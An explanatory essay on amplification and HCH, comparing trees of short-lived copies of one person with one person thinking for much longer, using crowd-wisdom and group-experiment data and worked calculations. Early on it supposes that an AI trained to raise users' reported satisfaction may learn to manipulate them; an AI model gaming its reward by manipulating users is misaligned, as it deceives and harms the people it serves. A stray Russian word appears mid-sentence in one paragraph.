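# Do Copies of One Person Gain Mainly from Extra Thinking Time and Labour? Amplification Compared with One Long Deliberation

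## What are amplification and a tree of copies?

Amplification is any procedure that uses many calls to a weaker reasoner to produce better answers than a single call gives. The weaker reasoner may be a person with only a few minutes to think, or a program that imitates such a person. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), developed the idea from about 2016 as a way to train machines on problems too hard for their trainers. In its best-known form, every call goes to a copy of the same person, and the copies form a tree. The copy at the top splits a question into smaller ones, gives these to further copies, and uses their answers to build its own.

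### Why amplify a person

Training a system requires some signal of how well it is doing. In Go the rules supply that signal, and for labelling photographs a person can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that a single person can neither do nor evaluate, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. One could wait years to see how a policy affected the economy, but a system learns very slowly from such delayed feedback. Using a more convenient measure is risky because a system trained to raise users' reported satisfaction, for example, may learn to manipulate them.

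Short samples of human reasoning are easy to collect. A dataset of ten thousand recordings of people thinking would be affordable if each recording lasted ten minutes, but not if each lasted ten years. Machine learning also needs the thinking in explicit form. According to *Factored Cognition*, the project page of Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on these ideas, the only concrete way to get it is to have people deliberate in many small tasks, each with a narrow view, and record what they do.

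A perfect imitation of someone thinking for fifteen minutes can do only what that person could do in fifteen minutes. In that time, with a computer, most people can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations. They can't learn enough physics to explain what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like, which is Ought's example of a question that is too hard. Amplification is a proposal for using short samples of thinking to answer such hard questions.

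Christiano illustrated amplification with a question about solubility. Suppose a question-answering system, A, can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds and access to A asks it how to quantify solubility, and A answers that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person got every fact in that answer from A, but chose the questions and did the division.

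Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for a human H working with several copies of an assistant X. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of sub-questions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then writes the answer. X learns to imitate this combined system, and the process repeats with the improved X. At the start X answers at random and H does all the work. X soon learns to answer easy questions, which lets H manage slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say. The imitation step raises its own problems, but one can set machine learning aside and ask what such a team could do.

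### HCH, and how the recursion ends

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) defined an ideal form of that team. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name, like the definition, refers to itself. Nobody could build this ideal version. Versions that could be built replace the perfect imitation with something weaker, such as a prediction algorithm's guess at what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm.

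Richard_Kennaway, a commenter on the post, pointed out that if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfectly simulated Hugh must do the same. Nothing in the definition prevents this, so Hugh has to behave sensibly. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that each Hugh should answer whatever he can and split up only what is too complicated. If every Hugh instead passes on his question unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and none of them does any work. When the questions are split, they get smaller at each level until some copy can reply directly, and the replies are passed back up. A Hugh facing a mathematical conjecture might see that he could prove it given three lemmas, and ask for each separately. The copy working on the first lemma might want three smaller lemmas, and a copy one level further down might simply see a proof. Copies can also pass along a count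 of how often the question has been divided, to avoid going round in circles, or report back that they got nowhere.

If the chain of questions never ends, the definition no longer determines a single answer. The commenter cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving that same answer. A tree full of such answers would fit the definition, since every copy of Hugh would answer as Hugh does after reading it. paulfchristiano agreed that a whole class of solutions exists in such cases and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. A tree of fixed depth avoids this problem because the copies on the lowest level have nobody to ask.

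### How big is a tree?

A node is one copy working on one question. Three quantities describe a regular tree:

- *t*, the per-node time: how long a single copy may think before it must answer and disappears.
- *b*, the number of questions each node may ask.
- *d*, the number of levels, counting the top one.

Such a tree has 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ⁻¹ nodes. To help readers understand HCH, cousin_it suggested imagining one day per person, ten queries each and ten levels, which makes 1,111,111,111 nodes and roughly three million years of work. In the same discussion, Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and thinking time. Ought, for example, uses fifteen minutes per node.

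Total thinking is the working time of all copies added together, which is three million years in cousin_it's tree. The longest chain is the longest sequence of thinking steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If every copy in that tree asks its ten questions at once, the longest chain is only ten days.

If each copy instead asks one question at a time and bases each question on the last reply, the longest chain can grow to equal the total. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage over a team of ordinary people. Many tasks may be hard to do in parallel, which hinders human teams, but each copy can start after the previous one has finished.

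Both patterns occur among the toy problems in their experiments, where a hand-written program stood in for the human. One problem is to add up the values of a function over all strings of six bits that match a pattern such as 0??1??. A node fills the first gap with a 0, then with a 1, hands off the two narrower patterns, which can be solved independently, and adds the replies. Another problem is to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle is repeated, say, 32 times. A node asks where the item is after 16 shuffles. It needs that answer before it can ask where an item starting from that position ends up after 16 more.

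### The tree, the relay and the long deliberator

A tree is one of several ways to use a supply of short-lived workers. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* classifies them. It starts with a worker, H, who has fifteen minutes, and a procedure, f(x, n), that must solve a task x with at most n calls to H.

The simplest scheme is one-shot, f(x, n) = H(x), which gives H the task and returns H's output. It solves only what H can solve in fifteen minutes.

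In the iterated scheme, H gets the task again and again, each time with the previous worker's partial answer and the number of calls remaining. With three calls, and with p₁ and p₂ standing for the partial answers, the steps are:

`p₁ = H(x, 2, blank);  p₂ = H(x, 1, p₁);  answer = H(x, 0, p₂)`

A relay is a line of short-lived workers, each continuing from the previous one's notes. With three workers, the first starts with a blank sheet and two calls remaining, the second picks up from there, and the third has no calls left and must finish. Ought considers a relay already much more powerful than a single call, because it can include a very large number of steps for thinking, sketching and revising. The notes must be short enough to write and read within the available time.

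In the recursive scheme, f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n), the worker can call further workers, who can call others in turn, up to n calls overall. These calls form the tree, and HCH is its limiting case, with no bound on n. Giving each question a budget enforces a finite bound. The worker answering it decides how much of that budget a sub-question may use, and gets the unused part back with the reply.

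Ought's taxonomy has no category for the long deliberator, one person who keeps thinking about the question, with memory intact, for the same total time as the whole tree. If a hundred copies in a tree work for fifteen minutes each, the long deliberator gets twenty-five hours, and a relay of a hundred workers gets the same total. The arrangements differ in how much of the thinking is kept after each fifteen minutes. The long deliberator keeps everything a person normally remembers, including hunches never written down. A relay keeps only the notes, and a tree keeps only the questions passed down and the answers passed up.

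### One node at work

In Ought's worked example, the top node receives the question "What is 351 * 5019?" and a workspace that at first holds only the question. The node asks for 300 × 5019, and the answer, 1,505,700, appears underneath. It then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. The remaining 1 × 5019 needs no multiplying, so the node asks for the sum of 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5019, and returns the reply, 1,761,669, as its own answer.

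Each sub-question went to a separate copy with a workspace of the same structure, and each of those copies could have split its question further. The copy that worked out 300 × 5019 never learned that the larger problem involved 351. Factored cognition means solving a problem in this way, through sub-problems that can be solved without knowing the whole. Multiplication suits it very well because the rules of arithmetic already determine how to split the problem. Ought set out to investigate how far other kinds of thinking can be split in the same way.

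In the ideal definition, a reply arrives instantly from the asker's point of view. In Ought's version for newcomers, you have fifteen minutes and can delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself. The copies are as capable and motivated as you and also have fifteen minutes of subjective time, but they run so fast that you see each answer immediately. One layer of copies is a one-step amplification, and giving every copy a hundred copies of its own starts the tree. The instant replies matter because if your clock ran while you waited, the entire tree would have to finish within your fifteen minutes.

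Real people don't reply instantly, so Ought considers three ways to simulate an instant reply. The first is to stop the worker's clock during the wait, but the worker can keep thinking, which largely defeats the time limit. The second is to have the worker specify in advance a simple program for combining the replies, but then the worker can't react to them. The third, which Ought prefers, is to stop the clock and have a fresh worker take over the workspace, including any notes, when the reply arrives. A node that asks several questions is then handled by several workers in succession.

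### Pointers and follow-up questions

In the setup described so far, nodes can exchange only messages short enough for a copy to read in the time it has. This rules out even some routine tasks, such as sorting a list of a million items, because a copy with fifteen minutes can't read the whole list.

Pointers remove this restriction. A pointer is a short reference that lets a node pass on material too large for it to read. In Ought's notation, when a node writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next copy sees only "What is #1 * #2?". That copy can open #2 and find 5019, or leave #1 closed and pass on a question about it, such as whether #1 equals 1. One pointer can stand for a whole book, and opening it shows the first sentence and another pointer to the rest. A node can then have the book summarised while reading very little of it. With pointers, a tree or a relay can in principle carry out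 any computation, but this doesn't guarantee that the copies will find the right one.

Another restriction of the plain scheme is that a copy answers once and disappears, so an asker who wants to know more has to start again with a copy that has heard nothing. Ought's extension allows follow-up questions by letting a node hold a pointer to another copy as it was after a given exchange. A node can ask for the size of an American football field, get 4,351 square metres, and then ask the copy that remembers the first question, "What about a soccer field?" It can also return to the earlier state and continue differently, or send pointers to two copies to a third and ask it to stage a debate between them. Real people's mental states can't be saved, so in experiments a new worker would read the record of the conversation and carry on from there. Christiano calls HCH with these additions strong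 HCH, and the plain version has become known as weak HCH.

Every node in the tree is the same person, with the same education and blind spots, yet the tree is meant to answer questions the person could not. One explanation is that a tree simply supplies more thinking than a single call, either in parallel or in sequence. The questions are whether this explains the tree's power, how the tree compares with one person who deliberates for much longer, and how a short time limit on each copy affects the comparison.

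## Which advantages of a group remain when every member is the same person?

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys the ways groups outperform individuals. It notes that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and that a hospital can perform many more kinds of procedure than any one person in it. Ten copies of one therapist could still see ten times as many patients, but a hundred copies of one surgeon couldn't do everything a hospital does, because none of them could run the laboratory or give an anaesthetic.

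Most groups average out their members' errors, make several attempts at a hard problem, and reject bad suggestions from individual members. Each of these advantages depends partly on how much work the members do and partly on how much they differ.

### Different expertise

The copies start with only one person's education and talents, but they can acquire some differences by reading different material. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 3,750 words in fifteen minutes, so a hundred copies could read 375,000 words, or several books, in that time, and each could become the team's expert on the few pages it read. AI Impacts notes that teaching someone often takes less effort than leaving them to work something out, so a copy that finds something useful can write it down for the others.

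Copies can specialise in this way only as far as their time allows. Surgeons train for years, which no copy can do in fifteen minutes, however many copies there are. Reading also does little for aptitude, so if the original has no feel for geometry, every copy will be weak at it.

The members of a real team also had to work for their expertise, but they did so over decades, before anyone asked them the question, whereas copies of one person have to do that work afterwards.

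### Averaging errors

In 1906 the scientist Francis Galton collected 800 guesses at the weight of an ox. Their mean was 1,197 pounds, one pound below its actual weight (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*). Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low. Copies of one person tend to err in the same direction, and one can calculate how much this reduces the benefit of averaging.

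Suppose that each of n judgements has an error with variance V (a measure of how widely errors spread), and that the errors in any two judgements have a correlation of r. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they are identical. The sum of the n errors then has n variances of V and n(n − 1) covariances of rV. Averaging divides this total by n², so the variance of the average is:

`V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n`

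The average of m independent judgements has variance V/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

`m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)`

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. At r = 0.5, ten copies are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than 2.

| Correlation (r) | Worth of 2 judgements | Worth of 10 | Upper limit |
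|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row describes deterministic copies, which always give the same answer to the same question, so averaging the answers of a thousand copies adds nothing to asking one. Real people sometimes answer the same question differently, and programs that imitate them may too, sometimes for a different reason. A program that lacks information about Bob's favourite colour may pick one at random each time someone asks, so two imitations of Bob can disagree on a question that Bob would always answer the same way. A vote among the imitations removes some of this noise, but at best it gives the answer Bob would usually have given.

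Van Dolder and van den Assem had unusually good data on how similar one person's errors are to each other. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects filled a large transparent container. The closest guesses shared €100,000. Many visitors guessed more than once, so the 1.2 million entries can be used to compare several guesses by one person with single guesses by several people. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the guesses, because a few wild overestimates would otherwise have dominated the result.

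Depending on the year and the sample, the average of five guesses from one person was as accurate as the average from 1.44 to 1.66 different people. The average of ten guesses matched that of 1.63 to 1.96 people. Part of this gain came from visitors improving at the task over the weeks. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's guesses to remove that effect, the average of even an unlimited number of guesses would match that of only 1.46 to 1.57 people.

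They explain this ceiling by splitting each error into a bias everyone shares, a personal bias (with variance τ²), and noise that changes from guess to guess (with variance σ²). Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging across people also removes the personal biases. Averaging any number of guesses from one person is therefore never more accurate than averaging one guess each from 1 + σ²/τ² people. This is the same as the 1/r limit, because two guesses by one person share τ² of their total variance of τ² + σ², so r = τ²/(τ² + σ²). Neither kind of averaging removes the shared bias. In 2015, the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses was 86% too high.

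The correlation fell as the time between guesses grew. Guesses one person entered together correlated at more than 0.8, and guesses several weeks apart at about 0.5. By the formula, the longer gap raises the ceiling from at most 1.25 people to about 2. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate the ceiling at 1.75 to 1.99 for someone who could wait as long as they liked between guesses. But the visitors chose when to guess, so other differences between quick and slow guessers may explain part of the effect.

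Smaller experiments disagree about whether waiting between guesses makes their average more accurate. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the gain was larger in a group that gave the second guess three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a preregistered analysis plan in *Measuring the crowd within again*. According to van Dolder and van den Assem, they did not find that the delay helped.

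Copies differ from one person guessing twice in two ways, one likely to make their guesses more alike and the other less. They all start in the same state, with the same things on their minds, like someone who guesses again with no time in between. But a copy doesn't know what the others guessed, so it can't simply stay close to an earlier answer. Forgetting an earlier guess may help, since Van Dolder and van den Assem cite earlier work in which people with smaller working memories gained more from averaging their own guesses. A correlation between 0.5 and 0.8 seems plausible for copies answering questions like the casino's, but that is a guess, and other questions could give quite different values.

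One can also lower the correlation deliberately. In studies that van Dolder and van den Assem review, people gained more from a second estimate if they had to base it on different knowledge or assumptions. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, used decomposition for this purpose. People who had already guessed a quantity estimated it again by a different method, splitting it into parts, estimating each part and recombining them. Asking one person repeatedly can также improve non-numerical judgements. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, 113 people made the same decisions about unfamiliar faces in three rounds, and combining each person's own decisions improved accuracy.

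### Repeated attempts

When the task is to find a proof or a fault in a program, one correct answer is enough, and averaging several answers doesn't help. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of solving a problem in one sitting, and each attempt is independent. Ten copies then have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 44 copies have a 99% chance.

But a success rate of 10% can also describe a person who always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine. Ten copies of that person still solve one problem in ten. Most people presumably fall somewhere in between. For example, someone with a 20% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest also has a 10% success rate overall. Ten copies of them would succeed 45% of the time, and no number of copies would get past 50%. Predicting what copying will add therefore requires knowing how much a person's results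 vary when they try the same problem again, which an ordinary test score doesn't measure.

Somebody also has to recognise the right answer when it appears. This is easy when the answer is the combination of a safe. Ten copies advising on economic policy may produce ten proposals and be unable to tell which is best, and picking one at random brings the chance of success back to 10%. A vote can help if the wrong answers are scattered, since the right one may then be the only answer to turn up more than once. But voting makes things worse if one mistake is tempting. If a person gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, many copies voting together will almost certainly choose the wrong one.

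Giving the copies different instructions helps here, as it does with averaging. A mathematician who always tries induction first can tell one copy to try induction, another to look for a counterexample and another to work backwards from the conclusion. Even deterministic copies will then do different things. However, the mathematician can only assign methods they already know or can look up.

### Discussion and catching mistakes

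Real groups also benefit from discussion, in large part because people object to each other's ideas. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. When groups discussed the last two problems, which nobody could solve, the suggestions they rejected were mostly wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the person who had made it.

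A group may do well just because it contains one very able person. Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, allowed for this by comparing groups of two, three, four or five with the *best* of equally many people working alone. The puzzle is to work out which of ten letters stands for which digit, in as few trials as possible. On each trial the solver proposes an equation in letters, such as A + B = ?, and the experimenter gives the answer, also in letters. The solver then guesses what one letter stands for and learns whether the guess is right.

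*Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) describes a study of 760 students. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. The three group sizes did equally well. Pairs did no better than the better of two people working alone.

Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, ran the same kind of puzzle on a smaller scale, with 30 people working alone, 15 pairs and 10 trios. The trios needed 6.7 trials on average, compared with 8.5 for the best of three people working alone and 9.67 for the average individual. Of the people working alone, 60% asked at least once for an equation they had already had answered, sometimes in a rearranged form, compared with 53% of the pairs and 20% of the trios. With so few groups, the difference fell just short of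 statistical significance. Everyone had a written record of the earlier equations, so forgetting can't fully explain the repeats.

Spotting a repeated equation takes attention but no special knowledge, so a copy could presumably do it. Wiley and Jensen also gave each student an algebra problem as a rough test of mathematical skill. Trios did well if at least one member had solved it, but the only trio in which nobody had solved it did about as well as people working alone. One trio is very little evidence, but if it is typical, three copies of someone weak at algebra would gain little from talking to each other.

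They also describe an earlier experiment by Wiley and Jolly, which used a creative task in which knowing the subject tends to fixate people on a wrong idea. Pairs with one knowledgeable member and one less knowledgeable member succeeded more often than their individual results predicted. Pairs with two knowledgeable members showed a similar tendency, but it wasn't statistically significant, and pairs with two less knowledgeable members did worse than predicted. The pairs of similar people, who are the nearest thing in that experiment to copies, gained less than mixed pairs or lost by working together.

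How much groups gain from interaction varies greatly with the task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested individuals and groups on tasks of increasing complexity, defined by the number of components and how far these depend on each other. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, groups were more efficient than even the most efficient individual on complex tasks but not on simple ones. In *The Task Space*, 1,231 people worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. The groups ranged from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. A code-breaking puzzle is therefore weak evidence about tasks in general.

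### When groups decompose a problem together

In the experiments closest to a tree of copies, a group splits a question into parts. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, put people into online chatrooms in groups of four and gave each group up to five minutes to agree on each of several estimates. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, a group can pool its members' guesses. It can also reason that the tower is about as tall as a building of 100 storeys, each about 3.5 metres high, and multiply.

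In their first study, the answers that 125 groups agreed on had an average error of 0.72, on a scale adjusted to make different questions comparable. Averaging the members' initial guesses would have given an error of 1.18. Groups that relied more on decomposition were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of −0.20 with error), although their members' initial guesses had been no better. Groups that talked more were not significantly more accurate, so extra talk alone seems to have helped little within the five-minute limit. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that groups do better because they put in more work.

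In the second study, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested the method directly by telling 30 groups to decompose the questions and another 30 to share and combine their guesses. The groups that decomposed had lower errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence is weak, because the p-value was 0.039 and the 95% confidence interval for the effect size, −0.09 to 0.61, includes zero. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, the psychologist Stafford praises the research but considers 30 groups per condition too few for a well-powered study.

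In the third study everyone was told to decompose, 80 people in groups of four and another 80 alone. Those who had worked in groups ended with more accurate individual answers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues regard this as a clean test of social interaction because everyone had the same opportunity to deliberate. Everyone did have five minutes per question, but in that time a group of four can put in twenty person-minutes of work, while a person alone can put in only five. The extra labour could explain some or even all of the groups' advantage.

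Corrective language may be part of the explanation. Expressions such as "too much", "too little" and "better" were more common in the group chats than in the notes of people working alone, and people who had used more of this language, or whose group had, made smaller errors afterwards. Breaking up a problem produces several intermediate figures, each of which another person can question.

### How much of the advantage is labour?

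These experiments differ in what they hold equal:

| Comparison | Is the labour equal? | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Many guesses by one person against one guess each by many people (van Dolder and van den Assem) | Yes, in number of guesses | Diversity |
| A group against the best of as many individuals (Laughlin and colleagues; Wiley and Jensen) | Yes, in number of people | Discussion, including any use it makes of members' differences |
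| Groups that decompose against groups that pool guesses (Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues) | Yes | Method |
| Groups that decompose against individuals who do (Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues) | No, four people against one | Labour, diversity and discussion |

Only the casino comparison separates labour from diversity, and it covers only averaging. The ideal experiment on discussion would compare a group of different people with a group of identical ones. Nobody can do this with people, but researchers can come close with language models.

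Even so, there is a fairly strong case that labour is the main advantage that remains. If a task splits into separate pieces and one person's skills are enough for every piece, a hundred copies can do a hundred people's work. This gain has no ceiling like 1/r, although the longest chain of dependent steps limits how much time it saves. Repeated attempts have no fixed ceiling either, provided that the person has some chance of success and can recognise it. By contrast, judging by the casino data, averaging the copies' estimates is worth less than averaging two people's, unless the copies can learn or differ. Copies can regain a group's range of expertise only as fast as they can read.

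Copies may waste less labour than a real team. Wiley and Jensen list common problems in groups, such as members leaving work to others or keeping quiet for fear of looking foolish. A copy has less reason to be embarrassed in front of the other copies and knows roughly how they will read an instruction, but if the original person is lazy, every copy will be lazy too.

Whether copies would gain from discussion remains uncertain. An older explanation of why groups judge quantities well is that they give more weight to their most competent members, which copies can't do because they are all equally competent. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks*, propose instead that people become more accurate individually during group interaction. Copies might gain in this way too if people improve by having to explain and defend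 an estimate, but not if they improve by hearing facts they didn't know.

The same doubt applies to catching mistakes. Perhaps the people in Shaw's groups overlooked their own errors because they were attached to what they had just proposed. If so, a copy that comes to the suggestion fresh would catch many of those errors, since it has the same knowledge without the attachment. Or perhaps the people who objected knew something that the proposer did not, in which case a copy would miss the error too. The repeated equations in Wiley and Jensen's experiment fit attachment or inattention better, while Wiley and Jolly's pairs fit the idea that the objector needs different knowledge. Copies may also agree too readily, since they find the same arguments persuasive. Wiley and Jensen mention a study in which even pairs of different students tended to accept each other's statements passively.

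The best case for discussion among copies is therefore that it can catch mistakes that come from the state a person is in rather than from what the person knows. Someone who has spent ten minutes building an estimate on storeys of 3.5 metres may never recheck that figure, while a copy seeing it for the first time may well ask whether it is too low. Asking this is labour too, but it requires a fresh view of the problem. A person who keeps thinking can't easily get one, except perhaps by putting the problem away for a few weeks.

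## Can a tree of copies match one person thinking for much longer?

Someone who keeps thinking about a problem may go stale, but can build each thought on all their earlier ones. A copy that thinks briefly and disappears can build only on what other copies tell it. How close a tree comes to matching the long deliberator therefore depends on how much of its thinking happens in sequence and how much of each copy's thinking reaches the next.

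### Total thinking and the longest chain

In cousin_it's tree of ten levels, where each copy has one day and can ask ten questions, the copies think for a total of about three million years, which is longer than our species has existed.

The longest chain can be anything from ten days to that whole total, depending on how the copies ask their questions. Let T(L) be the longest chain, in days, in a tree with L levels. A copy on the lowest level has nobody to ask, so T(1) = 1. A copy that asks its ten questions all at once waits only as long as it would for one answer, so each level adds a single day:

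`T(L) = 1 + T(L − 1), so T(10) = 10`

A copy that waits for each answer before asking the next question has to wait ten times:

`T(L) = 1 + 10 × T(L − 1), so T(10) = 1,111,111,111`

The values run 1, 11, 111 and so on, which are also the numbers of copies in trees with one, two, three and more levels. The chain is as long as the total because only one copy thinks at a time.

A sensible person would probably do something in between, such as asking five questions, reading the answers, and then asking five more. The 10 in the formula then becomes 2, because there are two rounds of questions.

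| How each copy asks its ten questions | Longest chain | Most that working side by side can speed things up |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10 days | 111 million times |
| Two rounds of five | 1,023 days (2.8 years) | 1.1 million times |
| Five rounds of two | 2.4 million days (6,700 years) | 455 times |
| One at a time | 1.1 billion days (3 million years) | no speed-up |

The last column is the total divided by the longest chain. The copies can't finish before the longest chain does, however many work at once.

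A tree can supply serial thinking as well as parallel labour, and in principle as much serial thinking as the long deliberator. But copies can pass their thinking to each other only through questions and answers. Suppose the top copy asks its questions one at a time and has just read the fifth of ten answers. By then its helpers have done 555,555,555 days of work, or about 1.5 million years. The second half of the work can draw on the first half only through those five answers and whatever the top copy concluded from them in half a day. Answers can include pointers to an enormous archive, but a copy still has to know what to look for and can read only a day's worth of it.

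Copies at the lowest level of the tree also do 90% of the thinking, and each has only one day and no help. Some of this work will be repeated. Vaniver, commenting on paulfchristiano's definition of HCH, noted that copies on different branches might prove the same widely useful lemma thousands of times. The long deliberator would prove it once and remember it. Saved answers could be reused when the same question comes up again, but this wouldn't work if two copies worded the lemma differently. Much of the tree's three million years of thinking may therefore be duplicated.

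### A task that splits well

In an online discussion in 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave an example of how a tree could do the work of a long deliberator. Suppose you are deciding where to buy a house. You would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter to you, such as safety and price. You could look at everything yourself if you had enough time, or, if you had enough clones, you could send one to check each feature of each neighbourhood. For each neighbourhood, another clone would combine the reports into an overall judgement. Others would then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.

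Suppose there are 200 cities with 20 neighbourhoods each, you care about 12 features, and every check, judgement and comparison takes an hour.

| Task | Hours for one person | Hours with enough copies |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 12 features of 4,000 neighbourhoods | 48,000 | 1 |
| Judging each neighbourhood overall | 4,000 | 1 |
| Comparing neighbourhoods in pairs | 3,999 | 12 |
| Total | 55,999 | 14 |

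The comparisons take 12 hours because each round halves the number of neighbourhoods, and getting from 4,000 to 1 takes 12 halvings. The copies finish the whole search in 14 hours, while a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 28 years.

This requires 48,000 copies in the first hour. With fewer copies, some tasks have to wait, and a bound that Richard Brent published in 1974 limits how much time this costs. Let T_1 be the time one worker needs for everything, T_inf the time with unlimited workers (which is the longest chain), and T_p the time with p workers. Then:

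`T_p ≤ T_1/p + T_inf`

The bound comes from going through the schedule for unlimited workers one hour at a time. If an hour has m tasks, p workers can do them in m/p hours, rounded up, which is less than m/p + 1. The m's add up to T_1 and the schedule has T_inf hours, so the total time is less than T_1/p + T_inf. No arrangement can take less time than T_1/p or T_inf, so the bound is at most twice the best possible time.

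By this bound, 1,000 copies could finish the house search in 70 hours, and 100 copies could finish it in 574 hours, or about 14 working weeks. A million copies could work through cousin_it's tree in 1,121 days, or about three years, if every copy asks all its questions at once, but they would be no faster than one copy if the questions are asked one at a time. The bound leaves out the time copies spend explaining tasks to each other, so the real times would be longer.

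The calculation also assumes that the person and the copies do the same 55,999 tasks. Both could take obvious shortcuts. If price alone rules out three-quarters of the neighbourhoods, checking it first cuts the total to 16,999 hours for either of them. But a person who searches for years also discovers new shortcuts. After fifty neighbourhoods they might realise that they can't stand traffic noise, which wasn't on their list, and then reject each noisy place within minutes. A copy that sees only one neighbourhood can't find out what it would mind after seeing fifty.

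The copies in the tree could imitate some of this learning. They could examine fifty neighbourhoods first, then have one copy read all the reports and improve the list of features before they start on the rest. That would add just a few hours to the longest chain. It would work if the lesson shows up in the reports. A complaint about noise probably would, but a vaguer sense of what makes a place feel like home might not.

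### A task that doesn't split

Other tasks involve the same amount of work, but every step needs the result of the one before. Suppose you calculate by hand the path of a comet that several planets are pulling on. You work out its position and speed for each day from those for the day before, and each step takes an hour. After 55,999 hours you know where the comet will be for the next 153 years.

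Here the longest chain equals the total, so a second copy has nothing to do until the first has finished, unless one of them finds a better method. The copies' one small advantage is that a fresh one can take over every hour, day and night. The work then takes 6.4 years instead of 28, entirely because it doesn't stop for sleep or weekends.

Most real tasks include some work that can be divided among copies and some that must be done in order. If the house-hunter wanted to spend a final year thinking over a shortlist, with each week's thoughts building on the last, the search would take at least a year, however many copies helped.

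A tree can still carry out the comet calculation, as a single line of copies that each do one step and pass the rest on as a question. The tree is much faster than the long deliberator at the house search and hardly faster at the comet calculation, but it can do both. It can do the comet calculation because each day's result is a handful of numbers, which fit easily into a question. Mathematicians working towards a proof also build each step on the last, but much of what they carry forward is a sense of which approaches look promising, and few of them could write all of that down.

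### HCH as a definition of considered judgement

The comparison with long thinking was part of the idea from early on. Paul Christiano offers HCH as the best way he knows to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he admits it has plenty of problems. He had described an earlier version in *implementing our considered judgment*, which explains in more detail what such a judgment would be.

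You receive a question, Q, and have a few days to answer it. You can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. You also have an oracle, J, which works like Hugh's machine. For any other question, J immediately returns your considered judgement, meaning what you would have written if you had spent the same few days on that question.

R[Q, J] is the answer you give to Q with the help of J, and R[J] is the set of answers you would give in this way to every possible question. R[J] should be at least as good as J, since you could repeat J's answers. If R[J] and J are the same, thinking further with J's help changes nothing, and J represents your considered judgement. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if its answers are allowed to be random.

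This definition holds you and your surroundings fixed and replays the same two days with a different question each time, so it doesn't involve anyone thinking for a long time. You don't get older or more tired from one question to the next, and your mood doesn't carry over. Everything a long deliberator would build up over years has to come from the oracle's answers.

For some questions, a tree of copies is clearly enough. Christiano's example is whether White can force a win from a given chess position. For each of White's possible moves, you ask the oracle whether White wins from the resulting position with Black to play. If the answer is yes for any move, White wins. You can recognise checkmate yourself, so the answers are right for finished games, then for positions one move from the end, and so on back to the start. Games that repeat positions need extra care. A long deliberator who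 examined every position would reach the same verdict, and both methods require only the rules and an enormous amount of labour, with no insight into chess.

The oracle can handle long chains too. You advance a calculation by one step and ask the oracle for the result of the rest, as in the comet example. *Implementing our considered judgment* allows a question to be a file of up to a gigabyte, so this works for any calculation that never needs more than a gigabyte of memory.

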